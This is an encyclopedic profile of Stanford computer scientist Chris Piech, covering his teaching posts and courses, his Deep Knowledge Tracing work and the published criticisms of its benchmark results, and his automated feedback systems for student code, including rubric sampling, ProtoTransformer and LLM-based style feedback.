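# Chris Piech: Stanford Computer Science Educator and Co-creator of Code in Place

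## Career, teaching posts and honours

Chris Piech is a computer scientist at Stanford University who teaches programming and probability and uses machine learning to study how people learn. Stanford's *Computer Science* directory lists him as Associate Professor (Teaching) of Computer Science, and he also holds a courtesy (secondary) appointment in the education school. In 2020 he and his colleague Mehran Sahami created Code in Place, a free online programming course with volunteer teachers. He is also first author on *Deep Knowledge Tracing*, a 2015 paper on predicting from a student's past answers whether the next one will be correct.

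### Education and appointments

Piech writes on his faculty page, *Chris Piech*, that he grew up in Nairobi and moved at twelve to Kuala Lumpur, where he lived until he left for university. In a profile published by the Graduate School of Education, also titled *Chris Piech*, Peterkin writes that Piech started at Stanford as an undergraduate in 2006. He stayed for a master's degree in computer science and a doctorate in artificial intelligence.

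Sources disagree on the year of Piech's bachelor's degree. Peterkin gives 2009, while two articles in Stanford's student newspaper, The Stanford Daily, give 2010: *Piech monitors student code in ‘Pensieve’ personal research project* (2018) and *Students, instructors share thoughts on free course ‘Code in Place’* (2020). Someone who entered in 2006 would normally finish in 2010, but some students finish early, so either year could be right. Peterkin and the Daily both date his master's degree to 2011, and the Daily dates his doctorate to 2016. Leonidas Guibas and Sahami advised his doctoral dissertation, which applied machine learning to student work. Before completing the doctorate, Piech taught CS221, Stanford's main course on artificial intelligence, in the summer of 2013.

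After his doctorate he worked as a lecturer, and it is unclear exactly when he became an assistant professor. Stanford's *CS109* (2017) course site, both Stanford Daily articles and a course syllabus from January 2021, Stanford's *Syllabus* (2021), list him as "Lecturer". But Stanford's *CS109* (2019) site lists him as "Professor", and a talk notice from about the same time, mediaX's *Algorithms for Assessments of Problem-Solving Tasks*, lists him as "Assistant Professor of Computer Science Education". His course pages consistently use "Professor" from September 2021, starting with the autumn edition of Stanford's *Syllabus* (2021). Most likely, he was appointed during 2021 and the 2019 titles were loose or premature, but course sites are informal and can't confirm this.

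Piech had been promoted to associate professor by January 2025, since he already used the new title in an earlier version of *Chris Piech* with news from that month. Some Stanford pages still list him as an assistant professor, including Peterkin's profile, Stanford Graduate School of Education's *Christopher Piech*, and Stanford HAI's *Christopher Piech*, the page for his affiliation with the university's institute for human-centred AI.

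### What a teaching-line professorship is

The "(Teaching)" in Piech's title is a formal category. *Chapter 2* of Stanford's faculty handbook, which covers appointments, describes a tenure line and a non-tenure line. Professors on the tenure line either have tenure, which means security of appointment until retirement, or work towards it, normally for no more than seven years. The non-tenure line has two branches, "(Research)" and "(Teaching)", each with assistant, associate and full professors. Time spent in either branch does not count towards tenure.

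An associate professor (teaching) starts with a term of up to six years. Stanford may renew the post for any number of further six-year terms, or grant a "continuing term", which needs no further formal reappointment. A continuing term is weaker than tenure because the university may end it if performance stops being satisfactory, or if a department changes its programme or runs short of money, normally with fourteen months' notice.

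A research professor's post normally lasts only as long as grants or contracts pay for it, a condition the handbook doesn't apply to the teaching ranks. The two branches also have different purposes. Stanford School of Medicine's *Overview of Appointment and Promotion Criteria* (2024) makes excellence in teaching the overriding requirement for a teaching-line post and sets no formal research obligation. Those rules don't bind the School of Engineering, where Piech works, but if engineering's rules are similar, he does far more research than his post requires. His faculty page lists seven papers for 2026 alone.

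Under the handbook, faculty may drop the word "(teaching)" from their titles in everyday use, which is why a course site can call Piech simply "Professor". The handbook also limits anyone to six years as an assistant professor (teaching). A promotion by January 2025 fits that limit whether he started in 2019 or in 2021, so the rule doesn't help to date the appointment.

### CS106A and its section leaders

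CS106A, Programming Methodology, is Stanford's version of CS1, computing teachers' term for a first university course in programming. Parlante, in *CS106A Syllabus*, describes it as a course for people who have not programmed before. It now uses Python, and Stanford's *CS106A Syllabus* lists topics ranging from numbers, text and lists to debugging and good style. Another topic is decomposition, which means breaking a large problem into small functions that are easy to write. Students learn mostly by writing programs, with a lot of help available.

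That help comes largely from other students. *The CS198 Program* is the home page of Stanford's section-leader scheme, in which about 100 undergraduates and a handful of graduate students work on the introductory courses. Each section leader teaches a small weekly class alongside the professor's lectures, grades coursework and helps students during office hours. Section leaders can come from any major. The scheme makes a very large course feel somewhat like a small one, and it depends on a steady supply of people who learned the material recently and want to teach it. Code in Place adopted the same structure, with volunteers from around the world as section leaders.

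Piech taught CS106A in spring 2018 and last taught it in spring 2023. He also taught CS221. He last taught CS106B (Programming Abstractions), the course that follows CS106A, in autumn 2016. In autumn 2019 he last taught CS398 (Computational Education), a research-level course on using AI and large datasets in education.

He also built software for his classes. In 2018 his CS106A students used Pensieve, a tool he made with Lisa Yan and Annie Hu. It saved regular snapshots of a student's code so that the student and a teaching assistant could review how the program developed. Piech told The Stanford Daily that midterm results that quarter were significantly better than in earlier ones. This is weak evidence for the tool, because the students and the exam also changed between quarters, and one student told the paper that Pensieve had never really come up in grading sessions. Piech and Chris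 Gregg, another Stanford instructor, wrote BlueBook, which replaces paper programming exams with computerised ones.

According to Stanford HAI, Piech has lectured and run programmes in Istanbul, Prague and Bogotá for CS Bridge, an introductory computer science programme.

### CS109 and its course reader

Piech's main Stanford course in recent years has been CS109, Probability for Computer Scientists. He taught it in autumn 2017, in spring 2019, in winter 2021 with Jerry Cain, and every autumn from 2021 to 2025.

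The course starts with counting possible outcomes and those that meet some condition. It then covers conditional probability, random variables and the standard distributions, followed by estimating unknown quantities from data. The last third is machine learning. Stanford's *Syllabus* (2024) lists, as one of its goals, making students careful about what a probability means. For example, a 53% chance of winning an election is different from a forecast of 53% of the vote.

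Much of the homework is programming. According to Stanford's *CS109* (2025) site, students in the autumn of 2025 had to distinguish random data from a person's attempt to fake it, and later to write from scratch logistic regression, a basic method for sorting examples into two classes. By 2026 the lectures in Stanford's *Schedule* ended with deep learning, diffusion (the technique behind many image generators) and reinforcement learning. Deep learning means training large neural networks, which are models made of many simple numerical units, by adjusting the strengths of the connections between the units until the outputs fit the data.

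Piech wrote the CS109 course reader, a free online textbook with interactive demonstrations. He drafted it over the winter break before the January 2021 term and released it in stages during the term. One forerunner was Stanford's *Probability for Computer Scientists*, a rough set of course notes from about 2017 with twelve chapters from counting to machine learning. By 2023 anyone could propose corrections and additions to the reader through the code-sharing site GitHub. Gregg, who took over CS109 for Stanford's *CS109* (2026) autumn class, still assigns it.

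He also wrote the "psetapp", a web application in which students do their problem sets. They can check their answers instantly, as often as they like before the deadline, without penalty. For full marks, they must also show their work, which staff grade partly by hand. A more recent addition is Personalized Exam Prep, a 15-minute meeting between each student and a teaching assistant in the week before an exam. Piech and Kelly Cochran, twice the course's head teaching assistant, published a paper on it in 2026.

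Like CS106A, CS109 had weekly small-group sections, and attendance was compulsory. Lectures were not recorded in autumn 2023. In Stanford's *Syllabus* (2023), Piech told students that an analysis of past classes had found better grades and ability in quarters without recordings, and guessed that this was because students came to class. The syllabus has no figures, and quarters differ in other ways, so this is little more than a plausible hunch. He supplied his 2022 recordings for anyone who fell ill.

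### The Piech Lab and its collaborators

Piech's research group is the Piech Lab. His faculty page links to it but does not name its members, so it is unclear who its current doctoral students are. In the page's publication list, Juliette Woodrow and Ali Malik each appear as co-authors on ten papers, Allen Nie on seven and Yunsung Kim on six, though co-authors may not belong to the lab. Woodrow also taught CS109 in winter 2026.

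Among senior colleagues, three matter most for the work in the following sections:

- Mehran Sahami, who holds three Stanford degrees and has long taught CS106A, co-advised Piech's doctorate and co-created Code in Place.
- Leonidas Guibas, a Stanford computer scientist known for his work on geometric algorithms, was the other doctoral adviser and co-wrote the main papers of that period.
- Noah Goodman, a Stanford professor of psychology and computer science who builds probabilistic models of human thought, worked with Piech on grading student programs and on measuring ability from test answers.

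Piech has written six papers with Emma Brunskill, who works on reinforcement learning, and six with John Mitchell. The papers with Mitchell are mostly about beginners' code.

Piech's publications go back to 2011, when he and Eric Roberts presented a paper in Mombasa on teaching computing with only a web browser. Several early papers used data from massive open online courses (MOOCs), which anyone can join and which may have thousands of students. One, from 2013, was about how students in these courses grade each other's work, and its co-authors included Andrew Ng and Daphne Koller, who founded the MOOC company Coursera. Many of the recent papers are about large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to write and discuss text and code. A few papers are on subjects outside education, including a more precise eye test and speech recognition for people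 who cannot read.

### Honours

Piech's faculty page has a single line of "best paper awards" from seven conferences. The labels beside the individual papers are more exact, and only four of the seven are plain best paper awards:

- 2019, Best Student Paper Award at AAAI, a general AI conference, for *Zero Shot Learning for Code Education*.
- 2020, Best Paper Award at Educational Data Mining, for *Variational Item Response Theory*, on estimating ability from test answers.
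- 2020, Best Paper Award at Learning@Scale, a conference on teaching very large numbers of people, for *Co-Teaching Computer Science Across Borders*.
- 2022, Best Paper Award at Educational Data Mining, for *The AI Teacher Test*, on how well early language models could teach.
- 2024, Best Paper Award at SIGCSE, the main American conference on computing education, for *A Large Scale RCT on Effective Error Messages in CS1*.
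- 2024, Best Undergraduate Paper Award at Learning@Scale, for *Handwritten Code Recognition for Pen-and-Paper CS Education*.
- 2026, Outstanding Paper Award at the Reinforcement Learning Conference, for *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

He shared all of these with co-authors, many of them students. He is listed first only on the 2020 paper on co-teaching, and last on five of the other six. In computer science, the first author has usually done most of the work, and a supervisor's name tends to come last.

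Piech also lists three Best of STEM awards, for 2024, 2025 and 2026, for the best use of AI in teaching and learning. He shares them with Code.org, a non-profit that promotes computer science in schools, and the winning product was an "AI Teaching Assistant".

Stanford's chapter of Tau Beta Pi, an engineering honour society, named Piech and eleven colleagues to its teaching honour roll for 2024–25. The society's Teaching Award that year went to the electrical engineer John Pauly. In Stanford TBP's *TBP Teaching Honor Roll 24-25*, a student praises Piech for getting to know his students in CS109, a class of more than 500.

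## Doctoral research and Deep Knowledge Tracing

In doctoral research, Piech studied whether software could give useful feedback on programming assignments in courses with far more students than the teachers could help in person. The dissertation, *Uncovering Patterns in Student Work*, is dated November 2015 on its title page and has a 2016 copyright. Guibas was the principal adviser, and Sahami and John Mitchell signed it as readers. Five chapters come from conference papers, of which Guibas co-wrote four and Sahami three.

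### The question and the data

Lectures are easy to copy online, but commenting on students' work still takes a teacher's time, and a MOOC may have ten thousand students per teacher. Online courses therefore tended to set either rich assignments with almost no staff feedback or short questions that a computer could mark. Piech thought the large number of students could also help, because thousands of people working on the same assignment make many of the same choices and mistakes.

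He collected five sets of student work, from Stanford, Code.org, Coursera and Khan Academy, a free site of lessons and exercises:

| Source | Students | Assignments | Submissions | Type of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan Academy | 1.0 million | 69 | 14.4 million | Right-or-wrong answers |
| Code.org | 1.2 million | 20 | 22.8 million | Maze puzzles |
| Stanford CS106A | 2,700 | 5 | 312,000 | Programs with loops and conditions |
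| Coursera, machine learning | 26,100 | 8 | 1.0 million | General programs |
| Coursera, human-computer interaction | 7,200 | 10 | 14,100 | Written reports |

Even simple programming tasks drew a wide variety of answers. The eighteenth of Code.org's twenty "Hour of Code" puzzles needs only a few lines, but 263,569 students produced 79,553 different programs while working on it. A teacher would have to comment on 7,127 of them to cover 90% of the submissions. In every programming dataset, a few programs were very common and many others were rare, so new ones would keep appearing however much data Piech collected.

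Piech split the feedback problem into understanding the student and then telling the student something helpful, and his dissertation deals almost entirely with understanding. He tested his models by how well they predicted what a student would do next or what a teacher would advise. This approach is reasonable, since trials on real students are expensive and their results are hard to interpret. But it also means the dissertation has no evidence that anyone learned more.

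Two chapters use the Coursera data. One describes Codewebs, a search engine for student code that finds interchangeable fragments. If two programs differ in only one fragment and give the same test results, the fragments probably do the same job. Once such fragments are merged, a teacher who marked 200 programs would cover nearly 25,000 of about 40,800 submissions to one problem. The other chapter presents a method for correcting the grades that students give each other by estimating how generous and reliable each grader is. On 63,199 peer grades, this method cut the typical error by about a third compared with taking the median grade.

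### Problem-solving policies from Code.org

A "problem-solving policy" is a rule that gives the best next step from any unfinished program. The obvious rule is to copy what most students did next, but students with an unusual program have often already made a mistake, and many go on to make another. Piech instead counted how often successful students passed through each partial solution. His method treats a common partial solution as cheap to reach and a rare one as expensive, and recommends the first step of the cheapest route to the answer. The same costs give a score for the path that a student actually took:

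$$\text{path score} = \sum_{x \in \text{path}} \frac{1}{\lambda_x}$$

Here λₓ is the number of times successful students visited partial solution x, and a lower path score is better. For example, a path through partial solutions with counts of 1,000, 500 and 10 scores 0.001 + 0.002 + 0.1 = 0.103, and almost all of that comes from the one unusual step.

Seven computing teachers labelled several hundred partial solutions with the step they would recommend. Piech's policy agreed with them on 95.9% of submissions for the fourth puzzle and 84.6% for the eighteenth, while copying the most common next step agreed on 81.1% and 49.0%. The path score also predicted whether students would complete the next puzzle. After the fourth puzzle, students with the worst paths had a 58% chance of doing so, and students with the best paths had a 95% chance. The gap was still 25 percentage points among students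 who had solved the fourth puzzle, all of whom would have received full marks in an ordinary class.

In his dissertation's abstract, Piech calls the relationship between path score and later success "almost perfect", based on an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.98. That figure describes completion rates across groups of students, so it greatly overstates how well the score predicts what one student will do. The relationship is also only a correlation, as Piech points out.

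### Program embeddings

For longer programs, exact matches are too rare for this method. Piech and his co-authors therefore turned each program into an "embedding", a set of numbers arranged so that similar programs have similar numbers. They ran each program, and each part of it, from many starting positions and recorded the situation before and after. In a CS106A assignment, for example, this meant the position and direction of a robot in a grid and the markers on the ground. A neural network learned to encode each situation as a list of numbers f, and each program A as a matrix (a table of numbers) M that turns the "before" list into the "after" list:

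$$f_{\text{after}} = M_A \, f_{\text{before}}$$

Multiplying the matrices of two programs should then give the effect of running one after the other. Predictions from the product of two matrices were nearly as accurate (92%) as those from a single matrix for the combined program (94%). Two programs can do the same thing in different ways and deserve different comments, so a second network, used to pass on comments, combined the matrices of a program's parts. With 500 annotated programs per assignment, each annotation reached about 214 more programs on a Code.org puzzle, and 12 and 45 on two Stanford assignments, with 90% of the comments correct.

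Those multipliers are large, but the "teacher comments" in this experiment came from a complex script, which is probably more consistent than real teachers. On the harder Stanford assignment, the method could pass along 44% of comments about what the program did but only 8% of those about style, where a human reader is especially useful. The programs also had no variables that students had defined themselves, which excludes most programming beyond the first weeks of a course. The next section covers later systems for harder assignments.

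### Bayesian Knowledge Tracing

Deep Knowledge Tracing (DKT) uses much simpler data: which exercise a student attempted and whether the answer was right. The method it challenged, Bayesian Knowledge Tracing (BKT), dates from work by Albert Corbett and John Anderson in the mid-1990s. BKT assumes that a student either knows a skill or doesn't. As Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016) explain in *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?*, it has four parameters for each skill:

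- the chance that the student knew it at the start
- the chance of learning it after each exercise
- the chance g of guessing right without knowing it
- the chance s of a slip, meaning a wrong answer despite knowing it

If p is the current probability that the student knows the skill, the predicted chance of a right answer is

$$P(\text{right}) = p(1-s) + (1-p)g$$

Suppose p is 0.4, with a 10% chance of a slip, a 20% chance of a lucky guess and a 10% chance of learning. The predicted chance of a right answer is 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48. If the answer is right, Bayes' rule raises p to 0.36/0.48 = 0.75, and the chance that the student has just learned the skill raises it to 0.775. If the answer is wrong, the same two steps lower p to about 0.17.

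BKT is appealing because a teacher can read these numbers directly. But someone has to label each exercise with its skill, and the model treats every skill separately, so success with fractions has no effect on the forecast for decimals. The standard version does not account for forgetting, so once a student has learned a skill, any later wrong answer counts as a slip.

### How Deep Knowledge Tracing works

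In *Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2015), Piech, Bassen and colleagues replaced all of this with a recurrent neural network. Such a network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a "hidden state", a list of numbers that summarises the sequence so far. In DKT the hidden state has 200 numbers that together represent what the student knows, and nobody decides in advance what each number means.

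Each answer first becomes a list of zeros with a single 1. The list has two positions for each type of exercise, one for a right answer and one for a wrong answer. The Khan Academy data had 69 types, so the list had 138 positions. When there are too many exercises for this to be practical, each combination of exercise and result gets its own shorter list of random numbers.

The network then updates its hidden state and makes its predictions:

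$$h_t = \tanh(W_{hx}x_t + W_{hh}h_{t-1} + b_h)$$

$$y_t = \sigma(W_{yh}h_t + b_y)$$

Here xₜ is the latest answer, hₜ₋₁ is the previous hidden state and hₜ is the new one. The Ws are weight matrices and the bs are constants, all learned from data. The function tanh maps each number to between −1 and 1, and σ maps each to between 0 and 1, so it can serve as a probability. With 69 exercise types, the output yₜ holds 69 forecasts, one for whether the student would get each type right. The best results came from a more complicated network, long short-term memory (LSTM), whose units keep their values until a "forget gate" clears them. This makes it easier to use an answer from much earlier in the sequence.

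Training compares each forecast with what the student did next. For one student, the total penalty, or loss, is

$$L = \sum_t \ell\big(y_t^{\top}\delta(q_{t+1}),\, a_{t+1}\big)$$

The term δ(qₜ₊₁) selects the prediction for the exercise the student attempted next, and aₜ₊₁ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The penalty ℓ is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the student's actual result. If the network predicted 0.8 and the student was right, the penalty is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. If the student was wrong, it is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. Confident mistakes therefore receive large penalties, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total penalty.

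DKT is very flexible. For 50 skills, Khajah and colleagues estimated that it has roughly 250,000 adjustable parameters, compared with 200 for BKT. Piech and colleagues acknowledged that such a model needs a lot of data and suits an online platform better than a small classroom.

### The reported results

The paper measured accuracy by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a model gives a higher forecast to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

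DKT reached 0.85 on 1.4 million Khan Academy answers from 47,495 students, compared with 0.68 for BKT. Using each exercise's average success rate alone gave 0.63. On a public benchmark from ASSISTments, an online tutor for school mathematics, DKT reached 0.86, while the best earlier result was 0.69.

"Deep Knowledge Tracing" described its ASSISTments result as a "25% gain in AUC". This is a relative gain, since the AUC rose by 0.17, from 0.69 to 0.86. It does not mean that the model predicted another 25% of answers correctly. A percentage of an AUC is also not very informative, because the scale effectively starts at 0.5. Measured from there, the score nearly doubled, from 0.19 to 0.36.

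The paper also reported that DKT could work without expert labels. On simulated students, it sorted 50 unlabelled exercises perfectly into the five hidden concepts behind them. On the Khan Academy data, it produced a map of which topics influence which, and the map grouped related topics together, such as those on angles or those on exponents.

For the last result, the team used DKT to simulate students on five ASSISTments concepts and compared ways of ordering 30 exercises. Planning eight exercises ahead gave the highest predicted knowledge, and practising one topic at a time ("blocking") beat mixing topics. This is the weakest evidence in the paper, because DKT both simulated the students and estimated how much they knew. Blocking's advantage is another reason for caution, since Khajah and colleagues cite psychological experiments in which real learners did better with mixed practice.

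### The 2016 criticisms

Within a year, Xiong, Zhao, Van Inwegen and Beck (2016) reported two related problems with the ASSISTments comparison. The dataset contained duplicate records, which can give a sequence model an unfair advantage because it has already received the answer it must predict next. The other problem was how DKT handled questions with several skills, which appeared once under each skill with the same result each time. Handling the duplicates properly removes DKT's claimed advantage on that benchmark, even over simple models of student ability and question difficulty.

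Later accounts of what Xiong's team found differ slightly. *When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?* says the team found a smaller gain than DKT's creators had reported. *Module 4*, a teaching module on DKT, instead says the team reported that Piech and his co-authors had used the same data points for training and testing. Xiong's paper does not allege that more basic error. The fault was in the data file, and it inflated the score even when training and test students were kept apart.

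Khajah and colleagues asked instead what DKT captured that BKT missed. They first noticed that the two AUCs had probably been calculated differently. The 0.69 for the best earlier result was an average of separate AUCs for each skill, while DKT's code pooled all the predictions. Pooling gives a higher score, partly because it rewards a model for reflecting that some skills are easier than others. When they ran ordinary BKT with pooling, its AUC was 0.73, compared with the 0.67 reported in the DKT paper.

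They then added three existing extensions to BKT. One allowed students to forget, which makes the model respond more to recent answers. Another estimated each student's general ability, and the last grouped exercises into skills automatically. The extended model roughly matched DKT across four datasets:

| Dataset | Extended BKT | DKT |
|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Simulated students | 0.80 | 0.75 |
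| University engineering (statics) | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| School Spanish | 0.846 | 0.836 |

On ASSISTments, the original gap between BKT and DKT was 0.19. The change in procedure accounts for 0.06 of it and forgetting for another 0.10, which leaves 0.03. Khajah's team used the same ASSISTments data and split as Piech's team, so duplicates may have inflated both numbers in that row. In the other three rows, which are better evidence, the two methods are close or BKT is ahead. Khajah's team could not repeat the Khan Academy test because they could not get permission to use the data.

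The critics conceded that DKT worked but disagreed about why. They had needed expertise and a separate fix for each weakness of BKT, while DKT picked up the same patterns with no special design. They argued that DKT had found fairly simple regularities, such as recent answers mattering more, and that a model with readable parameters could capture them too.

### Which claims survive

DKT's lasting contribution is its use of deep learning to model student trajectories, which Piech describes as the first such application in the abstract deposited with Stanford's library. This approach started a large family of models. *An Information-Theoretic Evaluation Framework for Benchmark and Model Diagnosis in Knowledge Tracing* (2026) cites DKT alongside successors that add attention (a way of giving more weight to the most relevant earlier answers), external memory, forgetting or question difficulty.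 DKT is now mainly a reference point for newer methods.

DKT's predictive advantage over standard BKT has also held up. *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026) still credits DKT and its successors with substantially better predictions than BKT. The original 25% figure is not a fair estimate of that advantage, given the duplicates, the mismatched AUCs and how easily an extended BKT caught up.

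As claimed, DKT doesn't need expert labels, but neither does the extended BKT. The extended BKT also grouped unlabelled exercises, and it beat DKT on the simulated student data that the DKT paper had used to demonstrate this ability.

The paper's abstract also promised "straightforward interpretation", a claim that has not held up well. The 2026 *Identifiability* paper describes DKT as giving up any readable account of the student's knowledge in exchange for accuracy, and notes that tutoring systems still use BKT in production. A tutor has to decide when a student has mastered a skill, which is a different task from predicting the next answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Modifying Deep Knowledge Tracing for Multi-step Problems*, write that DKT predicts well on recorded data but often gives inconsistent estimates for individual skills in live use. The loss function may be part of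 the cause, because at each step it checks only the prediction for the next exercise. On the Khan Academy data, predictions for the other 68 exercises could drift without any immediate penalty.

Piech and his co-authors planned a controlled experiment in which DKT would propose exercises on Khan Academy. Neither the paper nor the dissertation includes results from one, so the claim that DKT can produce better curricula rests on simulated students.

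## Automated feedback on student programs

A unit test runs a program on a known input and checks the output. It can show that a countdown stops at 2 instead of 1, but not whether the student miscounted or misunderstands how loops end. Someone has to read the code to work that out, which is slow. *Zero Shot Learning for Code Education* (Wu, Mosse and colleagues, 2018) reports that seven teaching assistants took about 25 hours to label 800 programs with the misconceptions behind them. Code.org users had built these simple programs from ready-made blocks. In 2014, Code.org had asked large numbers of teachers to comment on student solutions. It gave up after two years, when thousands of hours of work had covered only a small share of what students wrote.

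Pensieve, Piech's snapshot tool for CS106A, helped teachers follow a student's steps but left the comments to the teaching assistant. In one assignment, students drew a pyramid of bricks, and many went through six stages, starting with a single brick, then a row, then a grid. Lisa Yan trained a neural network on 130,000 images of pyramids at various stages to pick out students who took many unnecessary steps. Piech told The Stanford Daily that the steps a student took strongly predicted their midterm score. He wanted teaching assistants to spend extra time with students who worked hard but hadn't learned how to approach a problem.

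### Rubric sampling

Piech, Mike Wu and Noah Goodman then looked for a way to avoid most of the labelling. Their starting point was that teachers find it hard to work backwards from a program to a misconception, but easier to imagine what a student with a given misconception would write. In "rubric sampling", an instructor writes down the choices students make, the code that each choice produces and how often students make it. (A rubric is a list of the mistakes or misconceptions that a grader looks for.)

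Suppose the exercise is to draw an equilateral triangle. The instructor might guess that 70% of students use a loop and 30% repeat the code by hand, and that 80% turn by the correct 120 degrees and 20% by 60. A computer makes each choice at random with these probabilities, writes out the resulting program, and records the choices as its labels. A program with repeated code and the wrong angle comes up 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of the time. Wu's team generated a million synthetic programs this way and trained a neural network to predict the labels from the code. The method is "zero shot", meaning it needs no past student work, so it can help the first student who attempts an assignment.

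The team used eight Code.org exercises on loops, with 1.6 million submissions from 54,488 students, and tested the method on the first and the last. They left out the 20 most common programs, which a teacher could label by hand. Their main measure was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a system finds most real mistakes and flags few false ones. On the first exercise, the method scored 0.69 with an expert's rubric and 0.63 with an undergraduate's, compared with 0.29 for earlier methods. The undergraduate took an average of 19 minutes to write a rubric.

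Adding real, unlabelled programs to the training data improved the results further. Wu and colleagues projected that this version would give correct feedback 93.7% of the time across the eight exercises, compared with 96.2% for a human expert and 86.0% for a network given only each program's output. These percentages make every method look better than it is, because most programs don't contain most of the mistakes, so a system can score well by rarely flagging anything. The projection also depends on the six untested exercises resembling the other two.

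The rubric took 19 minutes, compared with 25 hours for labelling programs by hand, but the team still needed the hand-labelled programs to test it. Replacing the guessed frequencies with random numbers cut F1 by 0.26 on the first exercise, although the team recovered almost all of that loss by adjusting the frequencies until the synthetic programs resembled real ones.

The method's bigger weakness was that it treated a student's choices as independent. In a countdown program, for example, an off-by-one error looks different depending on whether the student counts up or down. *Generative Grading* (Malik, Wu and colleagues, 2019; published at a conference in 2021) removed this restriction. For the hardest Code.org exercise, the new simulator first chose the student's ability, so that a weak student would tend to make several related mistakes. F1 rose by 18 percentage points over rubric sampling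 on moderately common programs and by 30 points on the rarest. This was better than individual human graders, whom the team scored by how often they matched the most common answer among several graders. On short written answers to a citizenship question, the system reached an F1 of 0.93, just below the human score of 0.97.

Malik's team also used the system to help human graders. For each of 30 student countdown programs, half the graders saw the most similar program the simulator could produce, along with that program's labels and the differences between the two. These graders took 507 seconds on average and made 3 errors, compared with 1,130 seconds and 8 errors for graders working in the usual way. The test covered only one short assignment.

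### ProtoTransformer

Students writing Python for a university exam can name their own variables and combine ideas in far more ways than block programs allow, so writing a good simulator became impractical. *ProtoTransformer* (Wu, Goodman and colleagues, 2021) instead used a few graded examples from instructors. Chelsea Finn, a Stanford computer scientist who works on meta-learning, joined the team for this work. Meta-learning trains a system on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly.

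Each option on a rubric, such as "inserts the string in the wrong place", becomes a separate yes-or-no task. The system handles it in four steps:

1. An instructor marks about ten programs that have the mistake and ten that don't.
2. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's LLMs, turns each program into a list of numbers. It also receives the text of the question and of the rubric item.
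3. The system averages the lists within each group. Each average is a "prototype", a typical program with or without the mistake.
4. A new program goes through the same network, and the system assigns it to the nearest prototype.

If f(x) is the list of numbers for program x, and K is the number of graded examples in group c, the prototype is

$$p_c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} f(x_i)$$

and the probability that a new program belongs to group c is

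$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{-d(f(x),\,p_c)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-d(f(x),\,p_k)/\tau}}$$

Here d is straight-line distance, and τ controls how sharply the probability falls as the distance grows. In an invented example with two numbers per program, the "mistake" prototype is at (2, 0), the "no mistake" prototype is at (0, 3), and τ is 1. A new program at (2, 1) is 1 away from the first prototype and √8, or 2.83, away from the second. The probability that it contains the mistake is e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e⁻²·⁸³) = 0.368/(0.368 + 0.059), or about 0.86.

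Training on many such tasks adjusts the network's weights so that it places programs near the correct prototype. The team had 24,800 student solutions to 63 questions from eight Stanford exams, which gave only 259 tasks. So they created more from unlabelled code, such as identifying which Python keyword was missing from a program. These extra tasks improved the results by 6 to 7 percentage points.

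The team measured average precision, which is high when a system ranks programs with a given mistake ahead of those without it. For comparison, they used standard supervised learning to train a separate model for each rubric option on the same few examples.

| What the system had not met in training | ProtoTransformer | Supervised learning |
|---|---|---|
| Some rubric items | 84.2% | 66.9% |
| Whole questions | 88.1% | 64.5% |
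| A whole exam | 74.2% | 65.8% |

The system scored about 88% on new questions, compared with 65% for supervised learning and 82.5% for teaching assistants, which is the main result (middle row). But the teaching assistants' figure measures how closely they agreed when several of them graded the same work, so it is not quite comparable. The system scored below that figure on a wholly new exam, which is the most realistic test because a teacher would most want the system for an exam it had never seen.

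### How students rated the feedback

The system was first used live in Code in Place in 2021, on a diagnostic test near the end of the course. More than 12,000 students had enrolled, and Stanford AI Lab (2021) estimated that marking 60,000 answers by hand would take eight months of work. Volunteers graded a small sample of answers to each of the five new questions, and the system gave feedback on 16,000 solutions. People had written the message for each possible mistake in advance, and the student's screen highlighted the lines of code that had most influenced the system's prediction. The feedback did not affect grades.

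Some students' answers received human feedback instead. Stanford News (2021) reports that students rated feedback without knowing whether it came from the AI or an instructor. They agreed with 97.9% of the AI feedback and 96.7% of the human feedback, a small difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). The 1,096 students who answered a survey rated the usefulness of the AI feedback 4.6 out of 5 on average. Stanford AI Lab found no significant difference between genders or countries.

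These ratings show that students accepted the feedback, but they are weaker evidence that it was correct, because a beginner who has misunderstood a problem may not notice a wrong comment about it. The system's score of 74.2% on a new exam is another reason not to treat 97.9% as its accuracy, though the two percentages measure different things. The team did not test whether students wrote better programs after receiving the feedback.

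Piech also lists two later papers with Finn on interactive programs, where a grader has to play a student's game as well as read the code. One is on Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball.

### What large language models changed

All these systems could only give labels that an instructor had thought of in advance. An LLM can write free-form comments on a new program without graded examples. ProtoTransformer already relied partly on pretraining, as LLMs do. Its network started from CodeBERT, a model trained on a large collection of unlabelled code, and its score fell by more than 10 percentage points when it started from random weights instead.

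A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. LLMs are the best-known kind. Piech and Goodman co-wrote *Foundation Models for Education* (2022), a text from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, with nine others. Piech has also worked with Code.org on its AI Teaching Assistant.

Woodrow, Malik and Piech (2024), in *AI Teaches the Art of Elegant Coding*, used an LLM to give feedback on style, such as clear names and useful comments. Unit tests can't give this feedback, because a program can be correct and still be hard to read. Once their program passed its tests, Code in Place students could request style feedback and get it in about five seconds. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave feedback on names and comments, while fixed rules checked for unexplained numbers and for functions that were longer than 15 lines or repeated code. The LLM cost $90 for the course,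 or about 0.16 cents for each of nearly 56,000 requests.

The team ran a randomised trial, in which chance decided how each student received the feedback:

| Group | Students | Used the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate, with a prompt to look at it | 4,195 | 44.7% |
| Immediate, no prompt | 3,265 | 6.6% |
| The following week | 850 | 7.3% |

Woodrow and colleagues emphasised timing in their abstract, writing that students with real-time feedback were five times more likely to view it. But without the prompt, immediate feedback did no better than delayed feedback. The prompt clearly made the difference, though the trial didn't test whether a prompt would have worked as well a week later.

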